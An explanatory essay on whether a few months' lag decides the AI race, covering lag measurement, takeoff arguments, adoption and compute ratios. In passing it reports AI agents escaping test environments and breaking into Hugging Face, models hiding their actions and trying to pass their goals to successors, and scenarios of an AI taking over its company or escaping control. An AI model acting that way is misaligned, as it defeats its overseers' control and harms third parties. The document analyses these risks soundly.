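# Whether a Few Months' Lag Is Decisive or Trivial in an AI Race

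## What a lag is, and how a partial shutdown causes one

Several companies, and the countries that host them, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are at or near the front. Models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. With gaps this small, a developer that pauses its work may find that a rival has caught up or moved ahead by the time it resumes.

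A developer might want to restrict its newest model if, in testing, the model hides what it is doing or tries to escape its sealed environment. Engineers need time to find out why, and until they do, it would be prudent to keep the model away from some kinds of work. The developer can do this for a few months without shutting down altogether. But its rivals carry on in the meantime, and the fear that one of them will get ahead is a reason to leave the model running. The strength of that reason depends on how much a few months matter, and informed people disagree widely about that.

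OpenAI has already lost time in this way. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Over the summer of 2026, the company's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the time Parrack wrote, the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development.

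### What a developer can stop

Modern AI depends on compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train, study and run their models. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI, the most capable AI of the day. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single developer that divides its compute among three uses. Some of it runs finished models that answer customers' questions and do their coding jobs. Some goes to capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The rest goes to safety research, which is meant to make models less likely to cause harm. Gan's starting scenario assumes that capability research takes 50 percent of compute, customers 45 percent and safety research 5 percent.

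A developer may be using a suspect model in all of this work, and it can remove the model from some parts while leaving it in others. The developer can halt the training of successors, so that a process it does not trust doesn't produce a stronger model. It can stop using the model in its own research, where AI writes code and helps with experiments, and return those jobs to an older model or to people. It can also withdraw the model from customers.

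Each of these stops can happen without the others. For instance, a developer could keep training successors with an older model as the assistant. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require something similar by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to take part in AI research. It also considers a company that catches its models trying to pass their own goals on to the next model. The group writes that slowing down would probably help, but that the company would really want to stop using the offending model until the company has good safeguards.

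Engineers still have to run a suspect model to study it, so even a strict shutdown usually allows some use of it. The line between studying a model and using it for research is not always clear. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from its nine-month rule, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

Halting training or research delays the next, stronger model, but withdrawing a model from customers does not, because answering customers' questions uses abilities the model already has. In Gan's equations, a developer that moves compute from customers to safety research still reaches every later level of capability on the original date. If it takes the compute from capability research instead, it reaches those levels late, and Gan measures the delay in months. A developer that stopped serving customers would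 lose revenue at first, but it could even speed up its research by moving the idle chips there. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

Over a longer period, the revenue also helps research because it pays for chips. A company can also train on logs of its customers' sessions, or buy back data that an outside firm made with the model. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither during a slowdown. It also expects staff to keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models even when every chip is serving customers.

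A partial shutdown of this kind is a response to one model and ends when the doubts about that model are resolved. Pacing is a broader policy of deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than one could. Parrack envisions a developer doing research below full speed, for example under a cap on research compute, while still serving its customers. The think tank IFP warns that the word "pacing" is vague and could cover many different measures. Under either a partial shutdown or pacing, the developer does less research for some months while its rivals do as much as before.

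### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI, and a follower is one behind it. People often give the distance between them in months without saying what the months measure. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the leader's best model and the follower's at a given moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current level of capability. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped today. Gan (2026) distinguishes all three in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two rival countries. A leader that wants to pause needs to know the catch-up time, but the figure it can look up is usually the calendar lag.

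Suppose there are two separate races, with ability scored in points. In both, the follower has 100 points today, the score its leader had six months ago. Since then, the leader in race A has gained one point a month and the leader in race B has gained three. Both leaders now stop, and both followers keep gaining one point a month.

| | Race A | Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score six months ago | 100 | 100 |
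| Leader's score today | 106 | 118 |
| Follower's score today | 100 | 100 |
| Calendar lag | 6 months | 6 months |
| Capability gap | 6 points | 18 points |
| Catch-up time | 6 months | 18 months |

Something like race B could arise during takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and progress may speed up sharply. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) follows the AI Futures Project in defining takeoff as running from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project estimates that this would take eighteen months at full speed. On the accelerating path in *Agreements Have a Clock*, about a tenth of the progress comes in the first six months and about seven tenths in the last six. A follower that stays six months behind throughout is therefore close to the leader at the start and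 very far behind at the end.

Catch-up time also depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research and how much comes from diffusion, the spread of a leader's advances through publication, imitation, staff moves or theft. One form of imitation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger model and so acquires some of that model's ability.

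Gan compares followers that are all six months behind the same leader, with the same capability gap. One has far less compute than the leader and at first gets about four fifths of its progress from diffusion. It needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. Another, which has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, needs 4.4 months. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted the scenario to it, so the comparison illustrates how much a follower's compute and source of progress can matter, but doesn't measure any real follower.

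The calendar lag is least informative during a shutdown. In race A, three months after the leader stops, the follower has reached 103 points. The leader reached that score six months earlier, three months before it stopped, so the calendar lag is still six months. But half the gap has closed, and the follower is three months from drawing level. If the leader now restarts at its old pace, it is ahead by three points instead of six. The calendar lag shrinks to three months only after the follower passes the score at which the leader paused. If the leader had worked at half speed for those three months instead of stopping, it would have lost a point and a half of its lead. If the follower had stopped instead, the gap would have grown from six points to nine.

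### How researchers measure a lag

To measure a lag, researchers give models a common set of tests, find the earlier leading model that the follower's best model now matches, and count the months since that earlier model came out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer cyber lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) as a group.

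To put many tests on one scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI converted the abilities into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This capability gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek's, and CAISI estimated the calendar lag at about eight months.

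The rule for deciding when two models match can change the measured lag by months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the leading model's, the average rose to six months. The capability gap was eight points on Epoch's index under both rules.

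The choice of tests can matter more. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI used a set that included non-public tests and found a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) shows the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests.

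Another problem is that outsiders can test only the models they can access. Leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch warns that its figure may therefore be too low. If a leader withheld each new model for three months while its follower released its own immediately, a four-month lag by release date would be a seven-month lag by the date the models were ready. Similarly, in a partial shutdown, a developer that withheld a suspect model from the public but continued its research at full speed would appear to be losing ground on every public chart.

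Tests also saturate, meaning that models come to solve nearly every problem in them. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of mathematics problems and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1 percent. The formula for solving a task explains the contrast. When a task's difficulty matches a model's ability, one more unit of ability raises the chance of success from 50 to 73 percent. If the task is four units too easy, the same gain in ability raises the chance only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, a difference that a test of a few dozen problems cannot detect. A follower can therefore look level with the leader on old tests while being well behind on harder work.

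### What the answer turns on

Even a developer that knew its lag exactly would not know how much a few months' stop would hurt it. That depends first on whether a lead grows by itself, because the developer with the more capable AI also does faster research. It also depends on whether a lead shrinks as followers copy, distil or steal what the leader has found. Finally, it depends on whether being some months ahead gives a developer or country a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let it dominate all its rivals if it chose to, or only some months of better products.

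## The case that a few months can decide the race

People who think that a few months could decide the race argue roughly as follows:

1. AI that can do AI research makes that research go faster. A month during takeoff could therefore bring as much progress as years of work before it.
2. The leader can keep most of this progress to itself, at least for some months.
3. A large enough capability gap gives its holder military or economic dominance, even if the gap would otherwise have closed within a year.
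4. A leader that stops for a few months during takeoff may therefore hand that dominance to a rival.

Researchers can already collect evidence on how much AI speeds up research and how long advances stay secret, though the answers may change once takeoff begins. Nobody can test beforehand whether a given gap would bring dominance, so the argument relies on comparisons with past wars and technologies. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the rival would keep working during the stop and use its advantage.

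### Comparing the lag with the length of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary written for an online reading group on the book, the leader in some of the historical technology projects Bostrom considered was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

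How much a few months' lag matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose two AI projects are six months apart. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader has a superintelligence five months before the follower's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts twenty years, both projects go through nearly all of it at the same time, and the leader probably never gets far ahead.

The case is harder to make for a takeoff of a year or two, because the follower starts before the leader has finished. Bostrom thought the leader could still end up far ahead, because progress might be fastest at the end, as it is on Gan's accelerating path.

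Bostrom took faster takeoffs seriously, though he did not rule out a slow one. In *Superintelligence 6*, the same group's discussion of the book's chapter on takeoff speed, a participant found the case for a fast takeoff weak. The participant argued that spare computing power and unread text could give an improving AI a sudden boost only once, and that developers had probably used up both already. Better hardware would help all software, so it was no reason to expect anything special from AI. The remaining possibility was that a project would grow until it drove most of its own improvement, and the case for a fast takeoff still depends on that.

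Bostrom later applied the same reasoning to pauses in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He imagined that making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful team. The more competitors near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

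A developer can also lose its lead without stopping. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A company that stops using its newest model for research and goes back to an older one is slowed in the same way, though probably much less.

### A thirty-year lead in a few months

A month-long takeoff would make almost any lag decisive, but many researchers expect a slower one in which several projects advance together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could win even in a slower takeoff. He used the takeoff scenario of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with that view and expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

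Kokotajlo began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after steamships with iron hulls arrived, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he meant that one new ship could defeat a whole fleet of old ones. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the whole world of 1910. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries, but he concluded that one that did would have had a decisive strategic advantage.

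He then divided the thirty years by the speed of takeoff. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead does what a thirty-year lead once did. If it is 100 times faster, the lead needs to be only 0.3 years, or about four months.

The effect of a short shutdown therefore depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. At 100 times the old pace, a three-month lead equals 25 years of industrial-era progress, which is close to Kokotajlo's threshold. At 10 times the old pace, it equals two and a half years, and the history he cites gives no reason to think this would be enough. His argument makes a few months decisive only if the speed-up is near the top of the range he took from Christiano.

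The comparison with past armies also leaves out supplies. A German army sent back to 1910 might soon have run short of fuel and spare parts, because industry at the time did not make enough of them for such an army. A thirty-year lead in design is worth less without the factories and supply lines to support it.

Kokotajlo also explains how one project could get so far ahead when the rest of the world does more research in total. In his model, every project can use the public innovations plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most innovations to use, even if it produces only a small share of all new ideas. It also does research slightly faster than the others and keeps adding to its secrets.

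This works only if the secrets stay secret and the project can afford not to sell them. Kokotajlo doubted that spying would speed up as much as research, because spies would still be people working their way into human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades. Google's parent company was then covering large losses at DeepMind, and Kokotajlo thought that investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years.

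He saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in this slower takeoff. In his example, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut the lead to six months midway through. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress by then to be 30 to 300 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, which is three times the speed-up he began with.

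Kokotajlo worried mainly that the leading project's AI would pursue its own goals and take over, in which case the winner would be the AI rather than a company or government. Bostrom similarly thought that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it. If they are right, a leader that stops may lose the race to a rival's AI that the rival can't control either.

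### Trade, leaks and a conceded mistake

Christiano had objected to this kind of argument in Grace's reading group in 2014. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread around the world. A small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is enormous. It usually sells or licenses its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. He expected allies to share technology even in wartime, until only a handful of competing blocs remained.

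He also estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The objection is weaker now because AI budgets have grown a great deal since then. By the same arithmetic, a project that spent 100 billion dollars would need to become only about 100 times more productive.

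The point about selling is more serious for Kokotajlo, because a project that refuses to sell has less money for chips than competitors that sell. Patient investors can make up the difference for a while. But if AI is making the whole economy grow quickly, sellers' revenue will grow with it, and investors may struggle to keep up. A project can partly avoid this by selling access to its AI while keeping its methods secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Customers can still distil the model, though this gives them only part of what the leader knows.

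Kokotajlo eventually found a different flaw, which he said his critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, meaning roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

Suppose the leader has twelve secret ideas and the follower gains one idea a month. The follower needs a year to reach the point where the leader is now. Now suppose research everywhere becomes ten times faster, mostly because of ideas that both projects can use. The follower gains ten ideas a month, so the same twelve secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. The leader would need 120 secrets to stay a year ahead.

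Kokotajlo originally assumed that a project could start takeoff with a lead of 0.3 to 3 years and keep it for several years. He recognized that faster progress would shorten the lead needed for dominance, but not that it would also shorten the project's actual lead. He later thought that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

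The correction does not apply if each project relies entirely on its own research. Kokotajlo compared this case to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind providing 90 percent of both cars' acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds becomes much shorter.

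The argument that a few months can decide the race depends heavily on how much progress the leader makes in private. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. But he withdrew his original argument, and in the discussion below the review he said the corrected version led to "something close to the opposite conclusion" when many projects share in takeoff.

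Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano had also narrowed. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted only that a smaller group, such as a company, could do it. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, probably after its own AI had taken over the company.

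### The national-security version

Recent versions of the argument are mostly about the United States and China, so they avoid Christiano's doubt about companies. The best known is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

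Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a historical comparison. He says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and, by his figures, between 20,000 and 50,000 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

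These figures are consistent if military progress is about ten times faster than before, since two to three years would then bring as much progress as 20 to 30 years did. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of only a few months could be decisive relies not on these figures but on a faster takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to well beyond it in a few months. He suggests that the first superintelligences could win before anyone deployed them widely, for example by hacking and shutting down an enemy's armed forces. He also mentions new biological weapons and small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders.

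A country that is losing could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this too. Better sensors could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. But he claims that a lead of "a couple years" would give complete dominance, and it is hard to see how a country could invent, build and deploy all of this in a few months.

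In 2024 Aschenbrenner also considered the security of American AI companies so poor that China could easily steal their most important methods or their finished models. If security stayed that poor, an American lead in research would not remain a lead in capability for long. He wants the companies to improve their security quickly, and he wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it can slow down for safety during takeoff. If the lead is only two months, he expects the country to keep racing with no margin for safety.

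Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios for AI competition between the United States and China. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip export controls and limited the distillation of American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States has not taken these steps, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has also adopted its slightly weaker models faster throughout its economy and armed forces, which shifts the balance of power in its favour.

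Anthropic's argument for a growing lead starts with compute. The company cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. More compute allows a developer to run more experiments and find better methods. As AI takes over more of the research, Anthropic expects the advantage in methods to grow into "a durable lead in AI itself". This argument depends more on chips than on time, because a leader that stopped research for three months would lose three months of experiments but still have its chips when it resumed.

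The paper also cites Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, as an example of what one new model can do. With access to it, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. It expects that a government could put new abilities of this kind to military use within weeks.

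Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it competes with the Chinese developers it wants the government to restrict. Its scenarios also offer less support for the importance of a few months than they first appear to. The company expects a continuing contest, with no finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes a China that is a few months behind as "neck-and-neck", and attributes the large strategic benefits only to a lead of a year or two. On this view, losing a few months is dangerous mostly because the loss might grow.

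### From a better model to dominance

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the same concern in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, those projects could pull ahead and would then be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

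Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, replied within days in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots or uses AI in more of its factories. An American company might release the best model in September and lose first place to a Chinese company in October.

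Bauschard thinks that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could not detect the attacks, counter them or recover from them. This would be a serious advantage even if the two countries' models were level on other tests. Drones are a weaker example, because a better model does not by itself supply the minerals, energy, factories, trained engineers and military units that a country needs to use them.

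Aschenbrenner tries to fill in the missing steps with robot factories and economic growth of tens of percent a year. But he allows up to a decade for this industrial expansion to put the leader far ahead. Hacking is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to become decisive, because an attacker needs little new equipment. The leader would still have to find and exploit enough weaknesses before the other side repaired them, without provoking a nuclear response. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic shows that a few months would be long enough to do this.

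Bauschard also notices that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes when discussing China that it will obey the government that owns it. If AI can escape control, a government that reached superintelligence first, whether Chinese or American, might not be able to use it to dominate anyone. This would hardly reassure a rival, but it changes the reason for wanting to be first.

The belief that a few months are decisive could also lead to conflict before anyone has superintelligence. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner similarly expects that any country falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres while it still could.

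## The case that a few months hardly matter

People who think a few months hardly matter usually rely on one of two independent arguments. The first is that a technology changes the balance between countries only after many firms, factories and armies have learned to work with it. That takes years, so it makes little difference who had the best model in a particular month. The second is that the United States has so many more AI chips than China that it could slow its research for a while and still do more with AI than China can.

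### Inventing a technology and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the countries that overtook others during past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, most widely. A more common explanation is that they dominated the most important new industries while those industries were young. A general-purpose technology keeps improving and has uses across most of the economy, but people get its full benefit only after they change many other things to suit it.

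In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other new chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through one American industry after another. American colleges also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use the new methods. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It did not, and Ding credits the wider spread of computers through the American economy.

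In Ding's cases, decades passed between the arrival of a technology and its largest effect on productivity. If AI took twenty years to spread, a three-month delay at the start would be a little over 1 percent of that period. A country could lose far more time through poor training or slow regulators.

Ding's book is about economic power, but fears about the AI race are largely military. He and Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They found that electricity also changed warfare gradually, through many separate uses, and they expect AI to do the same.

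Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI at ordinary speeds and can stay in control of it, though they consider it important enough to compare with electricity and the internet. Researchers invent better methods, firms turn the methods into products, early users try the products, and finally whole organisations change how they work. Faster invention does not speed up the last step by the same amount. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took nearly forty years.

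Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey that found 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a follow-up essay in September 2025, they noted that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's non-paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after the first came out. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. They also cover the general public, and a few expert users could matter more in a military contest.

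The two authors expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because people there want evidence that takes time to collect. Mistakes are also dangerous in many military uses, though a government that feared defeat might accept risks that a hospital would not.

They acknowledge a limit to their argument. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and others who expect a fast takeoff. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly an AI as able and adaptable as people across nearly all work. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon, but they still disagree about how likely that is.

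### China's race to apply AI

If using AI matters more than inventing it, a country could be months behind on the best model and still come out ahead. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks China is attempting something like this. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a committee of the US Congress, he says Chinese policymakers are trying to get AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices more than they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any mental task people can. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he calls them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

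Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over 53 billion dollars in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend 650 billion in 2026 alone. With so much less to spend, Chinese developers have little choice but to compete on cost, and many release open-weight models. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who also appears in the podcast, says American companies privately admit they are uneasy about Chinese models. They still use them for simpler work because the models cost about 5 percent as much.

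China also has an advantage in manufacturing. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are testing humanoids on their assembly lines. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models and manufacturing reinforce each other, because factories and robots that run on AI produce real-world data. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, China is betting that models made for particular commercial jobs will pay off sooner than the most capable ones.

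Downloads and robot installations are evidence that China is trying to spread AI, but not that its economy has gained much. In a 2023 article, Ding argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, are more worried about China. They believe the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a weaker position in four others, including bringing AI into the economy and into national security. They note that China leads the world in installing industrial robots. But all three think being first to an advance may matter less than using it well.

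On this view, a developer that stops training new models but keeps serving its customers does little harm to adoption, because firms can keep learning to use the models they have. Withdrawing a model from customers does more harm. Someone who fears a fast takeoff would usually consider the halt in training more harmful.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks new ideas in AI spread to rivals within weeks or months, so the advantage goes to whichever army puts them into service fastest. The Pentagon has ordered its forces to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release, and Dotterrer counts every week a model spends in testing as a week in which rivals can catch up. On this view, a few months' delay matters little in research but could matter a good deal in using the results.

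### Abilities that need no slow adoption

The argument about use assumes that adoption takes much longer than the lag. Suppose an advance takes ten years to put to full use and a follower gets it six months after the leader. Both spend nine and a half years adopting it at the same time. If full use takes only three months, the leader has the full benefit before the follower begins.

Hacking is the clearest example of an ability that works almost at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3, working alone, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied patches that had not yet reached users and worked out which weaknesses they fixed. The defenders would still have to get the patches to more than 200 million people.

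AI research is another example, because an AI company can use a new model in its own work as soon as it has one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a group that tests AI models, and concludes that AI has probably already doubled the company's rate of progress compared with before AI contributed much. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy will therefore not necessarily slow a takeoff inside an AI company. This does not refute Ding or Narayanan and Kapoor, since hospitals and factories still have to adopt a better model.

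A takeoff could weaken the argument from slow adoption if it produced AI that did much of the work of adoption itself. Firms would not have to redesign everything around an AI that learned a job the way a new employee does. Factories, power stations and weapons would still take time to build, however. The case that a few months hardly matter is therefore strongest for the civilian economy and weakest for hacking and AI research.

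### Nine times the compute

Parrack accepts that the United States is only a few months ahead in research, but thinks its real advantage is in compute, and estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Bogaart and colleagues report a ratio of about seven to one, with 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 percent to China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives shares of 77 and 12 percent, a ratio of between six and seven to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one.

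The United States has nine times as much AI computing capacity as China. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new capacity doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would take about 28 months to reach what the United States has today. A three-month pause in research by the American companies would not shorten that time, because they could keep buying chips.

More compute also makes research faster, though less than proportionally. Some experiments can't start until others finish, and researchers working in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's work. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. These figures fit a square-root rule:

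research speed of A ÷ research speed of B = √(compute of A ÷ compute of B)

The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. Under this rule, a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast, so it can give up a lot of compute before it slows down much. The table applies the rule to an American lab that uses only part of its research compute, assuming both labs devote the same share of their chips to research.

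| Share of its research compute the American lab uses | Compute relative to the Chinese lab | Research speed relative to the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 29 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 57 percent | 2 | 1.4 |
| 100 percent | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The American lab could therefore put about 70 percent of its research compute into safety and security and still keep up. With twice the Chinese lab's compute, it would slowly pull further ahead. This is the main reason Parrack considers pacing feasible.

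By the same figures, if the American lab stopped all research for three months, it would lose roughly three months of its lead. After resuming, it would gain about 0.9 months on the Chinese lab every month and regain its old lead in a little over three months. It would never recover the extra lead it could have built up in the meantime.

But the record since 2023 does not fit the rule very well. If a lab started level with a rival that moved 1.9 times as fast, it would be almost six months behind after one year and about seventeen months behind after three. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. Perhaps the difference in compute was smaller in earlier years, or Chinese labs made up ground by copying and by using their chips better. If so, an American lab that stopped for three months might need much more than another three months to regain its lead.

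Parrack suggests a second use for the extra chips that does not depend on research speed. Each running copy of an AI uses compute, so if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. It could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still have more workers than China for all other work.

The American advantage in compute for other uses grows if China concentrates on research. Suppose China has 100 units of compute and the United States has 900. If China puts 50 units into research and the United States matches it, China has 50 left for everything else and the United States has 850, which is 17 times as much. If the United States started with 700 units, it would still have 13 times as much left.

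### Pooled chips, failed controls and a lost lead

One of the three objections Parrack takes up is that China might pool its compute while the United States cannot. The 3.5-fold advantage is between individual labs, so three or four Chinese labs of that size could cancel it by combining their chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for one lab to match the Americans, and that it had enough when leading American training runs used about 100,000 chips. The paper also projects that a single leading model will require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make matching the Americans harder.

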